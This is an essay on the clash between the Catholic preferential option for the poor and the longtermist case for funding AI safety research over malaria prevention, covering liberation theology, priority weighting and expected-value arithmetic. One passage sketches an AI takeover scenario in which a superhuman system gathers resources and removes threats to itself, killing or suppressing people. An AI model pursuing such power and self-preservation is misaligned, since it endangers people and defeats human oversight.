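# The Preferential Option for the Poor and the Weight of Vast Future Populations in AI Risk Priorities

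## What are the two claims, and where do they conflict?

Catholic social teaching and liberation theology, a Christian movement that grew up in Latin America in the 1960s, hold that the poor have the first claim on moral attention, a principle usually called the preferential option for the poor. Longtermism, a much newer view from secular moral philosophy, holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. The two views can lead to opposite decisions about the same money. For example, a funder with $1 billion might have to choose between preventing malaria deaths among very poor people and supporting research that slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI).

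Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them children under five in Africa, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Preventing it is cheap. GiveWell (2026), which looks for the most cost-effective charities, has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention over nineteen years, mainly for bed nets and preventive medicine, and estimates that the money will save more than 235,000 lives. Coefficient Giving (2026), a large American grantmaker, recently joined GiveWell in spending $276 million on some 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which should avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* cites a GiveWell average nearer $5,000. At these rates, the funder's billion would prevent something like 200,000 deaths. The estimate is uncertain. GiveWell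 reckons, for example, that only about 63 percent of the nets from its mass distributions end up hanging over a sleeping space. But even if the figure were twice too high, the money would prevent 100,000 deaths.

The research offers no benefit that can be counted as easily. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction by 0.001 percentage points or more. At 0.001 points, the money has only one chance in 100,000 of changing whether the catastrophe happens. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence to guide such figures. Thornley, in *Summary*, an outline of their paper, uses almost the same choice to show why the longtermist answer can look fanatical.

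In practice, a large funder can support both causes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives to both, mostly with money from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It raised its 2026 global health commitment from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On the AI side, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a total of $351 million for 2025 and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, then promised a further $2 billion for malaria alone. Each additional grant still goes to one cause or the other, though, and malaria programs could use the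 money. They received $3.9 billion in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025.

### The two principles

The option for the poor is a deliberate commitment to consider the situation of the poor first, and the word "option" does not mean that Christians may decline it. USCCB's *Option for the Poor and Vulnerable*, from the Catholic bishops of the United States, treats the condition of the most vulnerable as a basic test of a society and asks Catholics to "put the needs of the poor and vulnerable first". In a pastoral letter quoted on the USCCB page, the bishops called the claim of the poor the "single most urgent economic claim on the conscience of the nation". They also denied that the option sets one class against another, since its purpose is to let poor people take an active part in a common life. Development and Peace's *Preferential option for the poor*, from a Canadian Catholic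 aid agency, repeats an older formula, "a special form of primacy in the exercise of Christian charity". These phrases all give the poor priority, but none specifies how much.

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is one key moral priority of our time, which leaves room for others. Strong longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill defend, is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, meaning everything from perhaps a century onward. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, so a death in the year 3000 matters as much as a death this year. The argument from future numbers combines this moral premise with the factual claim that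 an enormous number of people could still be born. On this argument, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs present benefits, because so many lives depend on it. This argument, more than longtermism in general, could lead the funder to cut spending on bed nets.

### Risk, expected value and priority

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Examples include the risk of a virus that kills everyone and the risk of a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it. Malaria kills many people but is not an existential risk.

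Longtermists usually use expected value to compare a small chance of preventing a vast harm with a near-certainty of preventing a smaller one. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving the eight billion people now alive has an expected value of 80,000 lives. GiveWell's estimates also use averages and probabilities, so supporters of both causes rely on calculation.

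"The poor come first" can mean two things in such a calculation. Under lexical priority, the first claim must be met in full before the second counts, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. A funder who gave lexical priority to poor children at risk of malaria would spend nothing on AI research until every one of them had protection. Under weighted priority, which philosophers call prioritarianism, benefits to the worse off count for more by some finite factor. If a year of life for a very poor child counts three times as much as a year for a rich adult, her year outweighs a year each for two rich adults, but not for four.

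Much depends on which of these the option for the poor requires. A large enough number on the other side can overcome any finite weight, and Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their case survives priority to the worse off. Lexical priority would hold against any number, but it has a serious drawback, because every other claim has to wait until poverty ends, including the claims of earthquake victims who were never poor.

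### Why AI is the usual case

Longtermists sometimes make the same argument about asteroids. But Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometers wide hits the Earth in the next hundred years. For an existential catastrophe from AI far more capable than humans, they report that expert estimates tend to fall between 1 and 10 percent. Although these estimates are opinions rather than measurements, they are the main reason many longtermists rank AI among the largest existential risks.

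Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways the catastrophe could happen. In a takeover, an AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities gathers resources and removes threats to itself to achieve its aims, and ends by killing people or permanently suppressing them. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian government gets such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and relies on AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible. The argument has force because either outcome could last as long as civilization does. AI is also a useful example because, as Thornley points out, work on it could affect how good or bad future lives are. This gives it relevance even for a philosopher who sees no loss in people never being born and so may be unconcerned by extinction.

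Statements of this concern have recently become more urgent. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety initiatives, says, "The world is not ready for transformative AI," and describes critical unsolved problems that no one owns. Because it is a recruiting page from a committed funder, it illustrates the concern but doesn't prove it right.

Some critics think the concern is directed at the wrong dangers. The Reformed theologian Maaike Harmsen, writing in Christianity Today's *What Silicon Valley’s New Ethical Thinking Gets Right—and Wrong* (2024), criticizes technology leaders for an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development because of its long-term risks. She objects that the letter left out the harm addictive algorithms already do to young people. Harmsen accepts that foresight about future risks is good, but complains that a distant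 danger drew attention away from a visible harm. Believers in the option for the poor could make a similar complaint about malaria.

### Where the claims collide

Both principles start from the observation that people with power overlook people without it. A child in a Congolese village has very little say over how a foundation in San Francisco spends its money, and someone born in 2300 has none. Both traditions also treat indifference as a fault in its own right. Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of the very long-run future a serious mistake. The Second Vatican Council, in a passage the USCCB quotes, repeated an old saying that whoever leaves the starving unfed is killing them.

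Some projects satisfy both claims. Greaves and MacAskill count stronger healthcare systems as a defense against a pandemic that could end humanity, and poor patients could use those systems in the meantime.

Even AI safety research does not necessarily require choosing between people alive today and future generations. If the funder's billion dollars has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, it saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, fewer than the 200,000 or so that malaria prevention would save. But that figure assumes a deliberately low 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe this century. If the chance is 1 percent, the bottom of the expert range, and the money still averts one such catastrophe in a hundred, the expected saving rises to 800,000 people already alive. The research then saves more lives than malaria prevention, even without counting future people. This result is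 fragile too. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when the only major foundation with a focus on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, and they say that this neglect is crucial to their argument. With one funder now committing over $1 billion a year, the next billion probably buys less safety.

The two claims conflict when the benefit to people now living is too small to justify the research, and it is justified only if future people are also counted. A funder who follows the argument from future numbers would then allow preventable deaths for the sake of people who do not exist and may never exist.

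The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer worries that longtermism would repeatedly neglect present people. Her paper *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* examines whether longtermists could adopt a ban on such neglect that gives way only when the stakes are high enough. She argues that with tens of trillions of future lives at risk, the stakes would always be high enough to override the ban. Longtermists must either accept that their view could lead to systemic neglect of present people or find a new principle that sometimes puts those people first, and Hupfer considers and rejects several candidates. The option for the poor looks like a candidate from outside longtermism, but it differs from a general preference for present people because it would favor a poor child over a rich adult of her own generation.

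Christian critics often object to the calculation itself. In Christianity Today, Harmsen argues that the shepherd who leaves ninety-nine sheep to look for one makes no sense by the standard of maximum impact, and that the Good Samaritan did not ask whether helping the wounded man was the best use of his time. The parables have some force against longtermism, but they apply equally to funding bed nets over a hospital near home because the nets save more lives per dollar. An objection that applies only to the argument from the number of future people has to rest on what the poor are owed.

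### Two readings

On the strict reading, the option for the poor forbids letting the number of future people outweigh present poverty. The funder may still pay for AI research if the case for it rests on what today's poor stand to gain, but not on the ground that malaria deaths matter less than a minute change in the odds for trillions of future people. *Catholic Social Thought's Order of Charity and Balancing Clashing Sustainable Development Goals* comes close to this position on whether to spend on poverty or on slowing climate change. It places obligations to the marginalized above obligations to future generations, partly on the ground that the duty of care is directly proportional to need. This ranking fits the strict reading better than the argument for it does, because a duty proportional to need sounds like weighted priority, which would let a large enough number of future people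 outweigh the present poor.

On the limiting reading, the option restricts only the reasons and procedures behind AI risk work. The funder may count future people and may choose the research for their sake, but may not treat the poor as a quantity too small to matter, or decide without them. USCCB supports this reading by quoting Pope Francis's criticism of social policies that are "for the poor, but never with the poor". By that standard, donors and researchers who settled the matter among themselves would have gone wrong even if their calculations were correct. But the limiting reading has to explain the case where the poor are heard and the funder still chooses the research because there are so many future people. The child in Congo then goes without a net, just as she would have if nobody had asked her family, and it is hard to say in what sense she was given priority.

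## What kind of priority does the principle give the poor?

Catholic writers have used the option for the poor in at least four senses. It can be a lexical priority, which no number of future people could outweigh, or a weighted priority, which a large enough number could. It can also be a standpoint from which to view and judge a society, or a demand that poor people act and decide for themselves. The bishops, popes and theologians who shaped the principle seldom had to choose among these senses, because they were usually arguing against indifference to the poor rather than against a rival claim of equal urgency.

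### Medellín, Gutiérrez and Puebla

The Second Vatican Council, the worldwide meeting of Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, gave poverty little attention. Gustavo Gutiérrez, the Peruvian priest who became the best-known liberation theologian, later explained that most of the bishops and experts came from rich countries, and that for them poverty "remained a distant question". Latin American bishops represented 40 percent of the world's Catholics but held only 22 percent of the places, according to a speech by the Jesuit lawyer Frank Brennan (2014). Some of these bishops joined a small Group of the Church of the Poor.

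In 1968 the Latin American bishops met at Medellín, Colombia, to apply the teachings of Vatican II to their own continent. They promised to make the problems and struggles of the poor their own, and asked the Church to distribute its money and staff in favor of the poorest. They did not yet use the phrase "preferential option", but most scholars trace the substance of the idea to this meeting, as the theologian Stephen Pope notes in *Proper and Improper Partiality and the Preferential Option for the Poor* (1993). John Paul II instead traced it to a Vatican II text about recognizing Christ in the poor, and Smith, in *A Preferential Option for the Poor*, credits Pedro Arrupe, then head of the Jesuits, with first expressing it in 1968.

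Gutiérrez gave the idea a theological basis in *A Theology of Liberation* (1971), where he separated three senses of the word "poverty". Material poverty is the lack of what people need for a human life, and it is an evil. Spiritual poverty is openness to God, which has nothing to do with income. The third sense is material poverty taken on voluntarily, in solidarity with poor people and in protest against their condition. For Gutiérrez, Christians have to fight material poverty. His distinctions remove an old excuse for leaving people in it, which is that Jesus called the poor blessed and so poverty must be good for them.

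He often described the poor as those who die before their time, a phrase he took from Bartolomé de las Casas, the sixteenth-century Spanish friar who defended the Indigenous people of the Americas. Poverty in this sense includes hunger, untreated disease and exploitation as well as low income, and it ends in deaths that a different society would have prevented. The phrase fits people killed by malaria almost exactly, since most of them are under five. It also ties the option to survival from the start, so it is odd that later statements of the option contain so little about choosing between one group's survival and another's.

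Gutiérrez also held that "preference" presupposes God's love for everyone. Someone who loved only the poor would not be preferring them to anybody. In his account, the poor are the first to receive solidarity but not the only ones, and God's preference for them is the starting point from which he shows his love for all humanity. In a passage that Stephen Pope quotes, Gutiérrez attributed the preference to the nature of God, not to any moral or religious superiority of the poor.

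The phrase became official at the next meeting of the Latin American bishops, at Puebla in Mexico in 1979. In the passage Brennan quotes, they called on the whole Church to convert to "a preferential option for the poor, an option aimed at their integral liberation". "Integral" liberation covers a person's social, cultural and spiritual life as well as her material needs. The bishops also said that the poor merit preferential attention whatever their moral or personal situation, so a clinic that followed them would not consider whether a patient had caused his own illness.

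### The dispute over Marxism

Five years later the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith attacked parts of the movement in its *Instruction on Certain Aspects of the "Theology of Liberation"* (1984). It objected to the Marxist analysis of class that some theologians had used to explain why people were poor. It rejected the theory that class struggle is the fundamental law of history, and thought nobody could separate that theory from the rest of Marxism. The Congregation did not dispute that Latin American societies were divided and unjust, and it described landowning oligarchies, military dictatorships and the "savage practices" of some foreign investors.

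The Congregation argued that several errors follow once a theologian accepts the theory. Only people engaged in the class struggle are thought able to analyze society correctly, so a bishop's argument can be dismissed as the self-interest of the rich. Christians must see a rich person first as an enemy, whom they may not hate but must fight. They must put off loving every neighbor until a new kind of human being appears after the revolution. The poor of the Bible are equated with Marx's proletariat, the industrial working class, which matters because of its historical mission. The Congregation held instead that the poor matter whatever form their poverty takes, so a disabled beggar with no part in any revolution has the same claim as an organized miner.

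The complaint about postponed love could also apply to a longtermist who asks people alive today to bear losses for a much better future. But the Congregation was writing about revolution and hostility toward a class, and a donor who chooses AI research over bed nets need not be hostile to anyone.

The Congregation took care not to condemn the option itself. It warned against using its criticisms as an excuse for neutrality toward misery, and it accepted that the bishops at Puebla had reaffirmed the option "without ambiguity". It also pointed out that the bishops had made a second option, for the young, which almost no one had mentioned.

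Liberation theologians and their defenders replied that the Congregation had described a position most of them did not hold. For Gutiérrez, class oppression was a fact about Latin America, and anyone who claimed to stay out of the conflict was helping the winning side. He did not think that recognizing the conflict licensed hatred. Stephen Pope judges the "class enemy" charge misplaced though understandable, and finds Gutiérrez close to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who taught that Christians should love an enemy as a human being without loving what makes him an enemy. These theologians also did not substitute the opinions of the poor for social science. Pope is less comfortable with some of their rhetoric. He names Juan Luis Segundo, a Uruguayan Jesuit, as the best-known defender of a positive role for ideology, whereas Gutiérrez generally used the word for ideas that hide injustice.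 The Congregation named no theologian in its charge, so readers could not easily tell whom it was accusing.

A second document, the Vatican's *Instruction on Christian Freedom and Liberation* (1986), was more favorable to liberation theology. It described a "love of preference" for people oppressed by poverty, and said that the Church had pursued it through works of charity and by seeking "structural changes in society". It also said that because the option "excludes no one", the Church could not express it in ideological terms that would make it a partisan choice. Gutiérrez told Time, in *A Lesson on Liberation*, that the document "closes a chapter". The Vatican's attitude later softened further. Forde (2024), in *Arguing for solidarity with the poor*, reports that Cardinal Gerhard Müller, who led the same doctrinal office until 2017, called liberation theology one of the most significant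 currents in twentieth-century Catholic theology.

In this dispute, the Vatican rejected contempt for the rich and the idea that one class has a monopoly on truth. It did not say how far the needs of the poor should outrank other people's, so a reader could accept both instructions and still hold either a lexical or a weighted view.

### What popes and American bishops added

John Paul II avoided the phrase in his early social teaching but took up the idea in *Sollicitudo rei socialis* (1987), an encyclical, or formal papal letter to the Church. He wrote that the preference applies to decisions about the ownership and use of goods as well as to private charity. He held that private property carries a "social mortgage", meaning that owners have obligations to others because God intended the world's goods for all. He also extended the option worldwide, to the hungry, the homeless and people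 without medical care. He told political leaders to "give precedence to the phenomenon of growing poverty" and counted the loss of basic rights, including religious freedom and economic initiative, as a form of poverty.

The American bishops (USCCB) had already tried to turn the principle into guidance for a rich economy. In their 1986 pastoral letter, *Economic Justice for All*, they ranked some kinds of spending above others and asked citizens to judge economic policy from the viewpoint of the poor. The letter is detailed enough to show where lexical priority might apply and where it would stop applying.

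Leo XIV (2025) opened *Dilexi te*, an exhortation on love for the poor, with an early Christian community that had neither influence nor resources and was treated with contempt. He emphasized powerlessness there as much as hunger. He also described what the poor can do for everyone else. Saint Francis of Assisi was wealthy and self-confident until direct contact with outcasts changed him, and Leo XIV called the preferential choice for the poor a source of "extraordinary renewal both for the Church and for society". A rich person who follows this advice gains something, which is hard to account for if the only question is how to divide a budget.

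### Needs before luxuries

The American bishops come closest to lexical priority. In the USCCB's letter, meeting the basic needs of the poor is "of the highest priority" and must come before luxury goods, profits that do not serve the common good, and unnecessary military hardware. The bishops quote John Paul II, who said in Canada in 1984 that "The needs of the poor take priority over the desires of the rich".

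Within its scope, the bishops' rule is a strict ranking. Suppose one yacht gives its owner a little pleasure, and the same money would supply a village with clean water. A utilitarian adding up satisfaction might find that enough yachts, for enough owners, were worth more than the water. Under the bishops' rule, no number of desires for luxuries can outweigh the village's need.

Its scope is narrow, though. The formula compares a need with a desire, and John Paul II's other examples are similar. He put the rights of workers above the maximization of profits, the preservation of the environment above uncontrolled industrial expansion, and production for social needs above production for military purposes. In most of these cases, the lower-ranked side could give way without losing anything essential. These comparisons don't help a doctor with one dose of medicine choose between two dying children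 who are both poor.

The funder's choice between bed nets and AI research looks more like the doctor's. A catastrophe that ended humanity would kill poor people along with rich ones, so research that might prevent it serves a need for survival rather than a taste for luxury. A critic could answer that the research is a luxury if the danger is imaginary or the money has no realistic chance of helping. That would be a serious objection, but it depends on probabilities, which the formula does not cover.

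The bishops could give the funder a different reply. They hold that a community must help to meet basic needs unless "an absolute scarcity of resources makes this strictly impossible", and they found no such scarcity in the United States. Resources for fighting malaria are plausibly not that scarce either. The gap between what malaria programs received in 2024 and their target for 2025 was $5.4 billion, which the rich countries could cover by spending slightly less on luxuries. On this view, society should pay for both the nets and worthwhile research. This is a good answer to a government or a rich society, but a funder who has only her own billion dollars and cannot make anyone else pay still has to decide how to spend it.

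The bishops do not seem to have meant a full lexical ranking. Alongside the basic needs of the poor, they list wider participation in economic life, investment that benefits people who are poor or insecure, and the stability of families. They do not say what to do if these aims conflict. They describe them as norms that should guide choices, and say people will disagree about how to apply them. Puebla's second option, for the young, also suggests this, because a strict ranking can put only one group first and many young people are not poor.

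Scripture and Catholic tradition also limit what a poor person can claim merely by being poor. The theologian Gregory Baum wrote that in a conflict between rich and poor the Gospel demands siding with the oppressed. Stephen Pope finds this too simple. He cites Aquinas, who used a verse from Exodus to argue that a judge may not favor a poor man in passing sentence, any more than a rich one. Pope also thinks that obligations to family and friends, such as feeding one's children, still hold, and that concern for the poor may not be the "overriding and all-encompassing priority" that some of its advocates claim.

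Toward the end of *Sollicitudo*, John Paul II came near the question of survival when he discussed dangers that threaten everyone, such as a world economic crisis or a war that nobody could win. Faced with these, he wrote, the distinction between rich and poor would have "little value", except that people with more bear a greater responsibility. The passage should not be given too much weight, because he mentioned the dangers to urge action on underdevelopment and immediately added that they were not the most important reason to act. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a rule that no common danger may receive any money until poverty has ended.

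### Concern in proportion to need

Weighted priority has better support, most of it from Stephen Pope, who argues that the option is a proper kind of partiality rather than an unfair bias. An employer who promotes his nephew over a better candidate shows improper partiality, because family ties have nothing to do with the job. A nurse who goes first to the sickest patient is also partial, but for a relevant reason. Pope holds that moral concern should be "proportioned to need", where need includes vulnerability and powerlessness as well as lack of money. Poor people come first, other things being equal, because they are less able to provide for themselves. He regards this priority as a requirement of justice rather than optional generosity.

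Pope uses an example from Aquinas to explain how such a priority fits with equal love. A master may spend more on medicine for a sick servant than on his healthy son because the servant needs more, not because the master loves him more. Pope calls this response to need "care", to distinguish it from love as such. God can likewise give special care to the poor without loving them more than other people or thinking them worth more.

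This account makes the priority easier to reason about than Gutiérrez's does. Gutiérrez sometimes described God's preference as a mystery that defies logic, which leaves no way to work out how strong it is or when it might give way. If the preference follows need, a change in someone's needs should change her place in the order. But Aquinas's example, in which the servant is sick and the son is well, has the same gap as the bishops' formula. If both had the same fatal illness and the master could afford only one dose, giving in proportion to need would not determine who should get it, and other duties, including a father's duty to his child, might.

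Proportion also gives a prioritarian philosopher less than she would want. To calculate with weighted priority, she needs to know how much more a benefit counts when it goes to someone worse off, and she has to be willing to add the weighted benefits together. Nobody in this tradition supplies the weights. John Paul II, Gutiérrez and the American bishops do not say whether a year of a poor child's life counts twice or ten times as much as a year of a rich adult's, and they would probably find the question strange.

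Pope also raises a difficulty about adding up benefits across people. He wants to ground the option in the common good, the shared good of a whole community, which he says Catholic thought interprets in a "personalist rather than aggregative fashion". On an aggregative view, the good of a town is the total of what its residents have, so a large gain for most of them can make up for the ruin of a few. On the personalist view, it consists in the good of every resident, so a town that prospers by abandoning one neighborhood has failed, whatever its total. This view could support the strict reading without relying on lexical priority, because a funder who let children die for the sake of a higher total would be wrongly treating the common good as a sum.

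The argument also has limits, because the funder will leave somebody unprotected whatever she does, and a rule against abandoning anyone doesn't settle whom she should protect first. These writers also treat numbers as relevant. John Paul II wrote of "immense multitudes" without food or medical care, and complained that the poor were becoming more numerous. He clearly thought that a hundred million hungry people were a graver matter than a hundred. Someone who accepts this and still objects to adding up future lives needs to explain how the two cases differ.

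Another philosophical model doesn't use weights. *In defence of partisan justice* defends a bias toward the poor by combining the Latin American option with John Rawls's idea of the least advantaged person in a society. Rawls, an American political philosopher, thought that economic inequalities were just only if they worked to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. A policy that made comfortable people richer at that group's expense would fail this test, whether it benefited a million people or a billion. This model is much closer to the strict reading than a finite weight is. But Rawls designed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to a small chance of preventing everyone's death, including the deaths of the worst-off.

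### Judging from the side of the poor

The texts support the standpoint meaning more directly. The USCCB's letter describes a duty to judge economic and social life "from the viewpoint of the poor and the powerless". Someone who judged a trade agreement this way would consider the farmers it might ruin before its average effect on national income. She might still support the agreement, because considering the farmers first does not determine her conclusion.

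Liberation theologians often made the stronger claim that poor people are better placed to understand the Gospel and the injustice of the society around them. They called this the hermeneutical, or interpretive, privilege of the poor. Jon Sobrino, a Jesuit theologian in El Salvador, wrote that people can hear the Good News as Jesus preached it only to the extent that they adopt the perspective of the poor. Worland, in *The Preferential Option for the Poor and the Marian-Christian Perspective*, compares the role this privilege gives the poor to the one Marx gave the proletariat. The Congregation's worry about a class monopoly on truth applies most strongly to this claim.

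Stephen Pope defends a more modest version. He points out that poor people disagree with one another, so there is no single viewpoint of the poor to adopt. He also denies that poverty gives people special knowledge of technical matters. His example is debt conversion, which restructures what a poor country owes to foreign lenders. A family living on a dollar a day has no particular insight into whether it will work. But its members know what the country's debt has done to them, and Pope thinks this harm should count for more than it usually does in judging a policy. By the same reasoning, a mother in a Congolese village is no authority on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but she knows better than the staff of a San Francisco foundation what a season without mosquito nets is like.

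Pope's version also explains why taking sides can make a judgment less biased. People who have never been poor tend to leave out certain facts, so a committee of them can weigh the facts it has neutrally and still miss important ones. Including the experience of poor people corrects this error, much as a doctor makes a better diagnosis by listening to the patient. On this reading, the option is a demand for better evidence, which a longtermist has no reason to reject. It would change her conclusion only if the missing evidence were important enough.

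### The poor as people who decide

The fourth meaning goes further, because someone can take careful account of poor people's experience and still decide everything for them. The American bishops clearly reject this, since for them the option's main purpose is active participation. In the USCCB letter, they call it the ultimate injustice to actively mistreat people or passively abandon them as if they did not belong to the human race. A government could feed every family in a slum and still commit a version of this wrong by barring them from voting or organizing.

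Other writers in the tradition agree. Óscar Romero, the archbishop of San Salvador who was murdered in 1980, said that liberation would come only when the poor were "masters of, and protagonists in, their own struggle", and no longer simply received handouts from governments or the Church. John Paul II applied a similar principle to whole countries, writing that development depends on the initiative of the nations that need it and that those nations have to identify their own priorities. This would rule out some well-meant aid, such as giving vaccines to a country whose people had asked for roads, even if the vaccines saved more lives.

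The option must involve more than participation, however, since a child who dies of malaria will never take part in anything. The bishops seem to recognize this when they call basic needs the highest priority and participation only "a high social priority". They can consistently hold that survival is more urgent and that participation is the purpose of the whole effort. But the demand for participation is about who decides, not what they should choose. A village assembly with a limited budget would face the same choice between two urgent needs as the doctor with one dose. If its members chose to spend on a danger their grandchildren might face, the demand for participation would give an outsider no grounds to overrule them.

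### Two versions of the doctrine

The tradition has never fully agreed on which of these meanings matters most. *Which Preferential Option for the Poor?* (Curnow, 2015) describes the doctrine's history as a split into two branches. Brennan explains the difference in a speech about his earlier book. The Vatican tended to favor a version in which the option was a matter of ethical activity and told Christians whom to help. The Latin American bishops at Puebla had meant something broader that included conversion, a way of interpreting the world, and praxis, which is action that both follows from a person's thinking and shapes it.

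The two versions competed for decades. According to Brennan, the Latin American bishops moved toward the Vatican's version at their meeting in Santo Domingo in 1992, then returned to Puebla's at Aparecida, in Brazil, in 2007. Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis six years later, chaired the drafting committee at Aparecida. As pope he said that the poor "have much to teach us" and that the Church should let itself be evangelized by them. Brennan concluded that nobody could interpret the option in two separate ways any longer.

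That was optimistic, because in the same document Francis wrote that the option for the poor must "mainly translate into a privileged and preferential religious care", since the worst discrimination the poor suffer is a lack of spiritual attention. Taken literally, the sentence would make the principle mostly about priests and sacraments, and of little use in deciding whether a foundation should buy bed nets. Francis plainly cared about material poverty too, so it is better to read him as warning Catholics against treating the poor as only recipients of aid. Still, the sentence shows how much a pope could say about the option without ranking one material need above another.

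The two versions would start the disagreement with longtermists in different places. If the option concerns whom to help, the two sides would be arguing about how strong the priority is, and could discuss how many future lives would outweigh it. On Puebla's version, they would first have to ask who is making the comparison and what that person has failed to see. A funder could satisfy the first version by giving generously to malaria programs from an office in San Francisco. The second would also require her to listen to the people those programs serve and be willing to change her mind about what the money is for.

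## How do future numbers come to outweigh present poverty?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He argued that losing the last 1 percent would be far worse than losing the first 99, because nobody would live afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, quantifies the comparison by assuming that the survivors of the smaller war recover within a thousand years, and that Earth then has a steady population of ten billion for the rest of a billion years. On these assumptions, the smaller war would eliminate just under 8,000 billion years of human life, and extinction would eliminate more than a million times as much.

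Longtermists turned this comparison into an argument about priorities. As Greaves and MacAskill summarize him, Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, implies that we should maximize the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), reached a similar conclusion from broader assumptions. He argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, and if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some things people could do now would change the course of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and he would count making it one-millionth better as enough. He concluded that what matters most from a global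 perspective is the path our descendants take over those years.

Beckstead wrote only about which consequences are better. He set aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice, and he admitted that he was not very confident in his thesis. A funder could accept his whole argument and still believe she owed her billion dollars to children at risk of malaria.

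Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, a person ought to choose one of the best available options, provided that it breaks no serious moral constraint, such as the ban on torture, and overrides only fairly minor personal freedoms. They think a donor choosing between causes meets these conditions. But the large numbers establish only that the stakes are high, so a defender of the strict reading could still deny that the donor meets the conditions, because passing over the poor is itself a serious wrong.

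### From a million years to the Milky Way

Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population is 10^14, or 100 trillion people. They assume here that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives in each century. Their main estimate, 10^24, is ten billion times larger because they also consider what would happen if humanity left Earth. A civilization spread over the solar system could contain 10^27 lives, and one that filled the Milky Way could contain 10^36. If conscious computer programs are possible, the Milky Way figure rises to 10^45. Such programs would count as people because Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

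Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that any of this is likely. Their argument depends only on the average number of future lives across the possibilities, weighted by probability, and a few enormous possibilities dominate that average. A 50 percent chance that there will be no future people only halves it, but a 1 percent chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises it to a hundred times the 10^14 estimate. Even a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives. A skeptic can keep the average small only by being almost certain that humanity will never settle space, and Greaves and MacAskill think nobody is entitled to such certainty.

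### The billion-dollar example

Suppose again that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. With 10^14 future people, the work saves one billion (10^9) lives in expectation. With 10^24 future people, it saves 10^19.

At about $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets saves 200,000 lives. The same amount spent on AI safety does 5,000 times as much good on the smaller population estimate, and 5 × 10^13 times as much on the larger one. A charity would have to save lives for a dollar each to match even the smaller figure.

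The comparison probably overstates the cost-effectiveness of nets, because Greaves and MacAskill assume that the cost of saving a life stays the same however much anyone spends. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for its 2026 distributions at about $200 million, so if a donor gave it a billion dollars at once, the last lives might cost more to save than the first. But no plausible correction to the price of nets would make much difference to a factor of 5,000.

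### Which premise does the work?

Much of the result comes from counting people who do not exist yet. The research saves only an expected 80,000 people now alive, but counting possible people raises the figure to a billion. This version of the argument fails if possible people are not counted, though whether they can have claims on anyone is a separate question.

The argument also requires adding up small benefits to different people. No future person gains more than a one-in-100,000 chance from the grant. Some philosophers deny that benefits this small can together outweigh a large benefit to one person, however many people receive them. Pope similarly objects to treating the common good as a sum. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view would excuse too much. They argue that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, and someone cutting her carbon emissions could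 each offer only a tiny benefit to any particular person, yet people in these situations sometimes have a duty to act. But they concede in a footnote that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives, which may make the examples a poor guide to choosing between the near and far future.

The concession helps the poor less than it seems to, because the children whom nets would save are not identified either. GiveWell estimates that a 2020 grant for Guinea will provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one for every 940 nets. A family's net therefore has roughly a one-in-940 chance of preventing a death. That is about a hundred times higher than one in 100,000 but still small, and the case for nets also relies on adding up such chances.

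Ignoring when people live is just as important. Suppose the funder valued each year's lives 1 percent less than the previous year's. With 100 million lives beginning each year, the whole future would be worth about ten billion present lives, even if humanity lasted forever. The research would then save the equivalent of 100,000 people, half as many as the nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but they reject discounting, as do nearly all moral philosophers.

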